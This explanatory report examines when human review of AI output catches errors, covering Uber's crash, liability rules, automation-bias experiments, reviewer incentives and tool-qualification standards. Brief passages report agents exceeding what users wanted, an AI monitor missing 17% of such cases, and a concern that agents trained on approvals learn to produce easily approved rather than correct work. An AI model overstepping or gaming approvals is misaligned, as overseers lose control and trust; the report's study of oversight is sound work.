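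In draft findings it gave to the Senate, the NTSB also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. By the night of the crash, Uber had removed a second person and a separate automatic system, and it seldom checked the person who remained.

The NTSB's finding about the second operator concerns oversight, not Uber's motive for removing that person. Paying one person per car instead of two saves money, and it is reasonable to suspect that this influenced the decision. Uber said publicly in 2018 that the second person's job had been to make notes on the car's behaviour, which staff could do afterwards from its logs. Both accounts could be true, since a company that thinks of the second person as a note-taker may not notice that it is also removing a safeguard.

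The claim that a second operator would have prevented the crash is also an inference. That person might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian, or might have been looking down at a screen. Even so, among the cases in this section, Uber's comes closest to showing that a cut in human oversight contributed to a death. Fin's terms show an incentive but provide no evidence of harm. WISeR added a layer of review, so its delays are better evidence about badly designed review than about removing review.

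### AI laboratories and their own agents

AI companies have the same reasons as their customers to save staff time, and they often try new ways of working on themselves first. Letting an agent finish a task unaided is different from using the result unreviewed, because a researcher may leave an agent alone for three hours and then read everything it produced. If agents complete half of their tasks and fail at the rest, someone or something has to identify the failures, and this work grows as researchers hand over more tasks.

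Coding tools are a more direct example of removing human approval. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. In a March 2026 account of a new "auto mode", Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each action instead and blocks those that look dangerous. When Anthropic tested this model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%.

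Users approved 93% of the requests, but they may still have been reading them, since most of the actions may have been harmless. Whether auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, is worse than the prompts it replaces depends on how many of the same actions users would have caught. For some users, who had already turned the prompts off, auto mode added a check.

A laboratory that ruins its own experiment suffers most of the harm. It suffers a much smaller share if an agent damages someone else's systems or code with a hidden fault reaches millions of users. Its experience with internal research is therefore weak evidence about what would be safe for a customer designing beams.

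### Who pays when something goes wrong

Liability law can change a firm's incentive to review even if it has no rules about review. In the earlier sizing example, the engineer's review costs $150 and prevents $600 of harm, so the engineering office will keep it only if the office bears at least 25% of that harm. The office will keep the review if courts make it pay 40% of the harm, but if they make it pay 20% and the tool's vendor 80%, it will drop the review unless the vendor gives it a reason not to.

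The vendor might offer a discount of $150 per size in return for a genuine review. It could afford to, because it bears 80% of the harm and the engineer's check is therefore worth $480 to it. A contract can easily require the engineer's signature, but it would be much harder for the vendor to verify that the engineer had checked the work carefully.

The economists Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana have modelled this division of liability. In their model, a manufacturer decides how accurate to make an AI tool and what to charge for it. A user then buys the tool and decides how much effort to put into judging its advice. Errors harm a third party.

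When users judge an AI tool's accuracy correctly, making them liable works well, because they will pay more for a better tool and check its output as much as necessary. When they overestimate its accuracy, the manufacturer can sell them a worse tool at the price of a good one. Moving some liability to the manufacturer gives it a reason to improve quality, but if it bears all the liability, users lose their reason to check. The best rule may therefore divide liability between users and the manufacturer.

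The result depends on simplifying assumptions, including a single manufacturer and courts that can link the harm to the tool. Even so, a change in liability that makes an AI tool more accurate can also make its users less careful.

#### The new EU rules

The European Union is moving liability towards manufacturers. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate people for death, injury and some kinds of property damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent.

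Several provisions make it harder for a vendor to pass on the cost of harm. A contract can't remove the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If a defective sizing tool specified a dangerously small beam and an engineer approved it, the injured person could still claim full compensation from the vendor, which might then try to recover part of it from the engineer's firm.

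The directive helps less with errors that take a long time to appear. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. It can last 25 years if an injury was slow to show, but that extension would not cover a beam that collapses after 20 years, because the injuries are immediate. The directive could therefore greatly increase a vendor's share of the harm from early failures while leaving its share of the harm from later ones close to zero.

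#### Insurance and reputation

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability. If an insurer pays for every collapse and charges the same premium whether or not a design office reviews its designs, the office has little financial reason to review them. The insurer can restore some of that incentive by charging less to offices with good checks.

Excluding AI from a policy has a stronger effect, because the firm must then pay for the harm itself. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion should make a wealthy firm more careful. It may have little effect on the behavior of a small firm that would go bankrupt after one serious accident, but it could leave the victims without compensation.

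The risk to a firm's reputation works like liability, but only if people learn what the firm did. Within days of Herzberg's death, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and two months later the company closed its programme there. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* notes that Uber also reportedly settled with her family. Fear of such losses gives firms a strong reason to prevent accidents that are sudden, public and easy to trace. A missing search result that contributes to a pump failure three years later may never affect the search vendor's reputation.

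### Reviewers who absorb the blame

Greater liability can give a firm a stronger reason to review, but it may not if the firm can use the reviewer to reduce its own liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and the company behind it.

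In a variation on the sizing example, this can make a useless review profitable. Without review, the expected harm is $1,000 per size, and the firm bears 30% of it, or $300. A genuine review costs $150 and reduces the harm to $400, of which the firm bears $120. The firm pays for the review because the total of $270 is less than $300.

Now suppose that having an outside engineer sign the design shifts a third of the firm's liability to that engineer. The firm's share falls from 30% to 20%, whether or not the engineer reviews it carefully.

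| | Cost of review | Harm borne by the firm | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Genuine review | $150 | $80 | $230 |
| Signature without a real check | $10 | $200 | $210 |

The firm now does best by paying for a signature, which lowers its costs by $90 compared with no review but leaves the expected harm at $1,000. A law that required human review without specifying what the reviewer must be able to do could encourage this arrangement.

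How easily a firm can shift blame depends on who employs the reviewer. In many legal systems an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so blaming its own engineer may not save the firm money. Blaming an outside contractor or the customer works better. For example, a vendor can make human approval a condition of using its tool and then argue, after an accident, that the customer's engineer should have caught the error.

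The Uber case has some features of a moral crumple zone. FreightWaves reports that the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Marc Green, an expert on human factors, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB put the causes in the wrong order. He says that someone who had already completed the same test route 72 times would inevitably lose attention, yet the NTSB treated Uber's decisions as only contributing factors. Green understates how much the NTSB criticised the company. His argument also doesn't excuse the operator, since watching a television show is different from slowly losing concentration. But a firm that relies on a lone person's attention during a monotonous task, and rarely checks on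 that person, has caused much of the risk itself.

### What customers want

Customers can also encourage review by refusing to buy or use systems without it. Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that some businesses became more cautious during 2026 (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents change software in live use based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. By August, this had fallen to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

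The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations with autonomous agents. A result of 56% from a group of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if the sample were random. In both months, the respondents were instead VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people responded each month.

The mix of respondents also changed, with 53% having the final say over buying AI in August, up from 44% in July. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the share also fell among those decision-makers at organisations with agents, from 88% to 61%. But the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools changed just as sharply in the same month, rising from 31% to 59%. Businesses rarely adopt software that quickly, so differences between the two samples may account for part of both changes.

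Most of the businesses that already skipped human approval did so only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The survey therefore provides little evidence about safety-critical work, and the 56% who allowed or planned changes without human approval were not all ready to remove people from important decisions. Asked which one area of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of Plumb's respondents chose human review, more than chose any other area, although its lead over monitoring tools was too small to be statistically meaningful. This suggests that commercial pressure does not always move firms towards less review.

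One possible reason is their experience with automated tests. Among respondents whose organisations tested AI systems before release, 61% reported that, within the past year, at least one system had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. A business with hundreds of releases could easily have one such failure while its tests caught nearly everything else, so the figure is weak evidence about the tests' detection rate. But a manager deciding whether to remove the last human approval may give more weight to one failure that reached customers than to the tests' average performance.

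## Whether reviewers catch AI errors

The beam example assumed that an engineer catches 60% of the sizing tool's dangerous errors. The value of the review depends on that figure, but a firm can pay for review for years without measuring it. In experiments, professionals checking AI output have often missed more than half of the errors that researchers planted, although results vary widely with the task and how people check the output.

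People also miss errors when no AI is involved. In controlled trials of scientific peer review, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). A 60% detection rate is therefore a fairly optimistic assumption for anyone checking finished work for errors.

### Effective and nominal review

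To catch errors reliably, a reviewer needs enough time, the competence to recognise a mistake, information that doesn't come from the tool, the authority to refuse an output, and a reason to look. Review is effective if it meets these conditions and nominal if it doesn't. In nominal review, a person approves the output, but the approval is weak evidence that the output is right. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns governments against confusing the two, since a law can require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can judge the output.

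Suppose an engineer approves 500 beam sizes a day. An eight-hour day without breaks allows 58 seconds for each. If recalculating a beam takes three minutes, checking all 500 would take 25 hours, so the engineer can't be recalculating most of them. Even to a very competent engineer, a beam with the wrong span will look correct if the screen shows only the loads and spans that the tool used. Rejecting even 5% of the sizes would send 25 designs back every day, and a manager with a deadline might soon object. If the tool gets one size in 500 wrong, the engineer will see no errors on more than a third of days.

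This review is almost certainly nominal, but the number 500 alone doesn't prove it. If the sizes are for identical beams in a repetitive building, the engineer could check one thoroughly and then look for any that differ. Whether the review is nominal depends on whether the engineer has enough time for a real check.

Independent information is the hardest condition to meet for the search tool. A reviewer would need another source to find the missing crack report, such as the maintenance log or a colleague who remembers the repair.

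### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time and training tend to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

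The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product. The 30% error rate was also far higher than a hospital would probably accept. That may make the result less alarming than it seems, but it may also make it more alarming, because frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious than rare ones do.

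Experiments with language models have found a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

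Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial showed that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it couldn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

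*EduPanel* (2026) directly estimates how often experts catch AI errors, though in work that isn't safety-critical. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Even when they recognised a problem, they rarely changed their own ratings.

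A 10% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when real errors are rare. If the engineer had the same rates as these experts and checked 10,000 beam sizes, 20 of them wrong, the engineer would raise about 9 correct objections and 998 mistaken ones. The office would probably stop taking the objections seriously after the first hundred false alarms. Engineers may do better than these experts, because a bending moment has a right answer, whereas the quality of a lesson is partly a matter of opinion.

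The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people checking AI-suggested labels were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A form that lets an engineer approve a beam with one click but requires a written explanation for a rejection could therefore lower the detection rate.

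Reliance can also grow over time. In research that Spatola summarises, people who used systems designed to give quick, direct answers came to rely on them more. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. A reviewer's detection rate in the first week may therefore poorly predict the rate a year later.

### People and AI working together

AI advice can lead reviewers to make errors through automation bias, but its benefits might still outweigh those errors. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

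"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. In tasks where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

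Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

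Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so individual figures may be wrong, but the overall pattern closely matches their earlier one.

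People can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

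An earlier radiology experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues helps explain this result. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence even though both came largely from the same image. On average, AI assistance didn't improve their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case either to a person or to the AI than to have them work on it together.

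The experiments mostly measured average performance, whereas safety review exists to catch the few errors that could kill someone. They therefore don't quite show that a person should never review an AI that is better at the task. A reviewer who makes ten harmless mistakes but prevents one collapse lowers the average and is still worth having. Also, in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's advice and then made the decision, which is different from approving or rejecting finished work.

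Choosing the better of the person and the AI after seeing the results also slightly biases the comparison against the combination, because whichever did better may have been lucky. Even so, the results give firms a strong reason to test a reviewer and a tool together, since two good performers may not do better together than either does alone.

The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. But it fits the beam example. An engineer who takes the span and loads from the drawings and leaves the arithmetic to the software does the part where a person's check is most likely to help.

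### The contracting paradox

Checking AI output takes effort, and a reviewer may reasonably ask whether it is worth it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a "human-AI contracting paradox," in which giving people a reason to check AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose a reviewer receives a reward *R* whenever the final result is right. A reviewer who approves everything without looking earns the reward with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Careful checking catches a share *d* of the errors, so it raises that probability by *p* × *d*. If checking costs the reviewer *k* in time and effort, it pays only if

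*R* ≥ *k* / (*p* × *d*).

With *k* at $5 and *d* at 0.8, the reward must be at least $125 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and at least $6,250 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer would have to pay the reward in nearly every case, because nearly every result is right whether or not anybody checks.

Such a review could still be well worth doing. If an uncaught error causes $500,000 of harm and the error rate is 0.1%, the $5 of effort prevents $400 of harm on average. But no sensible employer would pay $6,250 for it. With these numbers, the necessary reward exceeds the harm prevented once the error rate falls below about 0.4%.

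The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says managers might respond by delaying the tool, accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable tool that keeps people alert. It recommends tools that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

The formula uses the difference between what the reviewer gets for right and wrong results, so a penalty can motivate checking just as a reward can. An engineer who would lose $300,000 in future earnings after a fatal mistake already has a reason to check. At the 0.1% error rate, the $5 of effort is worth it to that engineer if the chance of a missed error being traced back to the review is more than about 2%. This makes the paradox less severe for licensed professionals than for people paid by the task. The deterrent is weaker when failures take decades to appear, and a heavy penalty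 for bad approvals can make a reviewer reject too much.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. It covers any scheme in which pay can't be negative and depends only on whether the final results are right, including random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Under all of these schemes, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Spot checks of ordinary output don't solve the problem, because a reviewer who never looks at the work will pass almost all of them.

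How quickly the cost rises depends on the payment scheme. If pay increases in proportion to the number of correct results, it must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, which is 50 times larger at a 0.1% error rate than at 5%. For more complicated schemes, Yin and colleagues prove only that pay for a risk-neutral reviewer must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, which slightly more than doubles over the same range. These schemes might therefore be much cheaper, but Yin and colleagues don't give one that reaches this minimum.

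Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors in the AI's output in a random share of cases, which they call sentinel tasks, and to pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error corrected. The employer then controls how much a reviewer can expect to earn by checking. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the reviewer's detection rate is 0.8, a $125 bonus is enough to justify $5 of effort per case. Because the employer pays the bonus only for planted errors that the reviewer catches, the average cost is $5 per case, whether the AI's own error rate is one in 20 or one in a million.

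Reviewers must also judge the error rate correctly. With a reward of $1,000 and the same costs, checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than 0.625% of the time. If the true rate is 1% but months of good results have convinced the reviewer that it is 0.5%, the reviewer will stop checking. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models this kind of mistake. In the model, a better AI always improves the joint results of people and AI if people judge its ability accurately, but people who overrate it can reduce their effort so much that a better AI makes the results worse.

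#### An experiment with bonuses

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pay changes how people use AI advice. Their theory is that people accept the advice when the effort of working alone isn't worth the extra chance of being right. If avoiding that effort is worth 1 unit to someone, and a right answer is worth 10 units more than a wrong one, it is rational for them to accept advice up to ten percentage points less accurate than their own judgement.

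In one study, 180 people recruited online had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and confidence for each picture, then chose to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. One group earned £0.06 per correct answer. A second earned £0.03 per correct answer, plus a fixed £0.03 bonus for solving a picture correctly themselves. A third also earned £0.03, plus a £0.06 bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low.

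| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI answers accepted without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people simply accepted the AI's answer, but they barely improved overall accuracy. Some participants, most commonly those offered the fixed bonus, chose to "solve" a picture and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Several said they did this. The targeted bonus directed effort where it was more useful, but participants found the work more mentally demanding and finished fewer pictures.

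The gains in accuracy are uncertain because the overall difference was only one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Groups of 60 people are normally too small to distinguish such a difference from chance, although it was highly significant in the researchers' weighted test. The change in behaviour was much larger and more convincing. The experiment suggests that an engineering office shouldn't pay for signs of independent work, such as the number of designs an engineer recalculates, without testing whether the engineer finds more errors.

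### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at recognising errors because they no longer do the work themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are poorly prepared when they need to step in.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts the problem into a formula. People gain skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it by passively accepting its output. To keep their skill from declining, they must work on at least a share *h* of cases without decisive input from the machine, where

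*h* = *γ* / (*φ* × *π* + *γ*).

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how much skill a person gains from one failure, and *γ* is how much a person loses from one passive case. If *φ* is 20 times *γ*, people must work on half the cases themselves when the AI fails 5% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 0.5% of the time. The paper's own estimate for radiology is also above 90%, which would remove most of the time AI saves.

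This result depends heavily on how much people learn from checking output that turns out to be correct. In the basic model they learn nothing. The paper also considers the case where they learn something, and notes that the necessary share still rises as the AI improves. But in the same example with a 0.5% failure rate, the share falls from 91% to 9% if actively checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, and to 32% if it teaches a tenth as much.

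The practical conclusion depends on how much reviewers learn from checking correct work, which is hard to measure and probably differs between tasks. An engineer who recalculates a correct beam gets much the same practice as one who recalculates a wrong beam, but one who only looks at a correct beam and clicks "approve" may learn almost nothing. The model therefore supports active checking more than it supports keeping AI out of nine cases in ten.

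### Two readings of the evidence

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, sees the evidence as a reason to rely less on human approval. He told The Register that people are inconsistent and that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*. People who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but gradually stop after weeks of false ones.

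Amazon instead limits what agents can do and keeps a named person responsible for each one. Fixed rules block destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. The person who deployed an agent is responsible for any outage it causes, even if nobody approved the particular action.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that repeated approval wears people out, but they blame the design of the agents more than the people. An agent may produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, then ask for a yes or no. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct. They want developers and employers to treat the reviewer's attention as a design requirement as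 important as the agent's abilities.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results of a search engine, whereas approving an agent's actions requires a much better understanding of what is happening. This reply is convincing for long agent tasks but less so for the plant's search tool, although engineers may never learn through practice to notice when the tool silently omits something.

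Both sides have weaknesses. Amazon sells tools for building AI agents, so it benefits if customers accept fewer human approvals. Its own practice has been mixed. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that in March 2026, after outages on its retail website, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) connects the outages to inaccurate advice an AI agent took from an old wiki. The added reviews don't contradict Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer's review of a risky change is very different from a user's hundredth approval of the day, but they do suggest that Amazon still considers some human review valuable.

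In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on experiments about particular remedies but don't test their full set of proposals. They acknowledge that users may dislike designs that make them think harder.

The more useful reading depends on whether the danger comes from an action or a wrong answer. A permission limit can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it can't stop the sizing tool from recommending a weak beam, because the tool is permitted to recommend beams. An office could limit the tool to short spans and ordinary loads, but something would still have to check the numbers within those limits. For safety-critical design, Brandwine's criticism of repeated approvals is therefore stronger than the proposed replacement.

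### Remedies for inattention

Planting errors is the most useful remedy because it encourages reviewers to pay attention and measures how often they catch errors. An office could change the span on a few beams, or remove a relevant report from the search results, and see whether the engineer notices. The search test is especially valuable because when the tool really does omit a report, nothing in the results shows that it is missing.

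Measuring a reviewer's detection rate requires many cases. An engineer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%.

Planted errors must also resemble real ones. If every planted error is an absurdly thin beam, engineers will learn to look for those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made in the past, which are realistic but limited in number. In safety-critical work, someone must also remove every planted error that the reviewer misses before it reaches a drawing or a maintenance plan. The tests also monitor employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to evaluate performance, which may lead reviewers to concentrate on passing the tests.

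Reviewers can address automation bias more directly by forming a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did so too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. In the beam example, an engineer who first sees the tool's bending moment of 62.5 kilonewton-metres may only check that the arithmetic looks reasonable. If the engineer has already taken the 6-metre span from the drawing and calculated 90, they will immediately question the tool's answer.

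Before using the search tool, an engineer could list the kinds of records that should exist. For an old pump, these might include inspection reports, previous repairs and the original bracket design. The engineer could then notice a missing category, but might still not notice that an unexpected crack report was missing. Working out what to expect takes time, and if the engineer has to size every beam in full before looking at the tool's answer, the tool saves almost none. A rough calculation is often enough to reveal a large error, so the extra time may be modest for simple beams and much greater for complicated structures.

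Fewer reviews can catch more errors if the office chooses them well. Suppose that 10% of beam sizes contain 70% of the errors. If an engineer hurries through all the beam sizes and catches 20% of the errors, that is less than half of what the engineer would catch by studying only that 10% and finding 60% of the errors there, which is 42% of the total. The improvement depends on knowing where the errors are. The other 30% of errors would receive no human review, so the selection should also include any beam whose failure could kill someone.

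*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, supports directing people's attention. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic light, based on ratings by three other AI models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

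But a green light on a wrong recommendation could make that error harder to catch. Errors could also be harder to catch if the sizing tool's own confidence decides which beams an engineer reviews. If the tool misreads a span as 5 metres, its confidence in the calculation will be just as high as if it had read the span correctly. It would be safer to select beams partly by features that don't depend on the tool, such as an unusual shape or a load much larger than on similar projects.

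Rotation and practice are the remedies with the weakest direct evidence, but they are fairly easy to try. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. An office could have each engineer size one beam in ten without the tool and then compare the result with the tool's. This would preserve skill and give the office a second, independent calculation for those beams. Rotating engineers only between AI-assisted tasks might relieve boredom without giving them practice at the underlying work.

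None of these remedies will help much if the reviewer lacks time or authority. An office that planted errors would find that an engineer approving 500 sizes a day misses most of the errors, but it would still have to reduce the workload or hire more people.

### What a weak detection rate implies

Suppose an office tests its engineer with planted errors and the engineer catches 5% of them. The review then costs $150 per beam but prevents only $50 of the $1,000 in expected harm, so it fails the cost rule. The office should change the review or stop paying for it.

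That doesn't make the beams safe. The chance that a dangerous size gets through is 0.19% with the review and 0.2% without it, so if either figure is too high, both are. A low detection rate removes a reason to trust the output and gives no new reason to think the tool makes few errors.

The detection rate also affects how past results should be interpreted. If reviewers found one real error in the last 10,000 sizes, the best estimate of the total is fewer than two errors if they catch 60% of errors, but about 20 if they catch 5%. An office that doesn't know its detection rate can't tell whether it has few rejections because the tool is good or because the reviewer is inattentive.

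A single catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. An engineer might catch nearly every beam that is obviously too thin and almost none with a plausible but wrong span. Dropping the review would then remove good protection against thin beams, but keeping it unchanged would still let most of the wrong spans through. The office could keep the quick check for thin beams and have someone separately compare the spans with the drawings.

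A review that the office knows is nominal can be worse than openly having none. A fabricator who believes an engineer has checked every size may ignore a beam that looks too light, and the office may put off buying a better check. Until it has one, the office can have engineers size the beams whose failure would be dangerous and use the tool only where a wrong size would do little harm.

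## How safety standards and the law sort tasks

An office that uses its sizing tool only where a wrong size would do little harm is sorting tasks by how much harm an error could do. Safety standards have sorted software tools in a similar way for decades. One such tool is a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. A faulty compiler could introduce a mistake into a car's braking software even if the programmer's code was correct, and nobody can check millions of instructions by eye.

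Standards committees had to decide when developers may trust a tool's output without checking it. Their answers depend on whether an error in the tool could reach the product and whether a later step would catch it. If an error could get through undetected, developers need tool qualification, which is formal evidence that they can rely on the tool without verifying its output each time.

### Three engineering standards

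IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating boiler. It divides development tools into three classes. EL-Sayed (2024) gives examples of each in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions.

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code, because the tool's output doesn't contribute to it | Text editor, requirements tool |
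| T2 | Fail to reveal a defect, but not create one | Tool that measures how much of the code the tests cover |
| T3 | Introduce a defect | Compiler |

LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, says in its guide *Test tool qualification for functional safety* that developers must assess how much they rely on each T2 or T3 tool and how it could fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it conforms to its specification.

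T1 tools need no such assessment. EL-Sayed criticises this because an error in a T1 tool can still affect safety. Suppose a T1 requirements tool loses the line saying that the boiler must shut down above a certain pressure. The programmers may never write the shutdown function, and the software may pass every test because nobody wrote a test for the shutdown.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, rates a tool's impact and error detection separately. Impact is TI1 if a malfunction can neither introduce an error nor hide one, and TI2 if it can do either. Error detection runs from TD1, which means high confidence in preventing or catching the tool's errors, to TD3, which means low confidence. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A higher level means developers need more evidence before relying on the tool.

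| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1, developers don't have to qualify the tool. Above that, they can point to a history of successful use, evaluate how the vendor developed the tool, test the tool itself, or choose one that the vendor developed to a safety standard. For the most safety-critical vehicle functions, ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods more strongly than a good track record.

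The aviation standard DO-178C is the most directly relevant to dropping human review. It requires a tool to be qualified when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies the tool's output. The qualification evidence must give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces. Because the tool is compared with the process as the standard prescribes it, a developer couldn't justify a poor tool by showing that a tired reviewer did no better.

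A companion document, DO-330, sets five qualification levels, with TQL-1 the most demanding. If a failure of the aircraft's software could be catastrophic, a tool whose output goes into that software needs TQL-1. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developers also use its results to justify skipping work beyond the check it automates. Aviation authorities judge tools project by project, so a general certificate from a testing body isn't enough.

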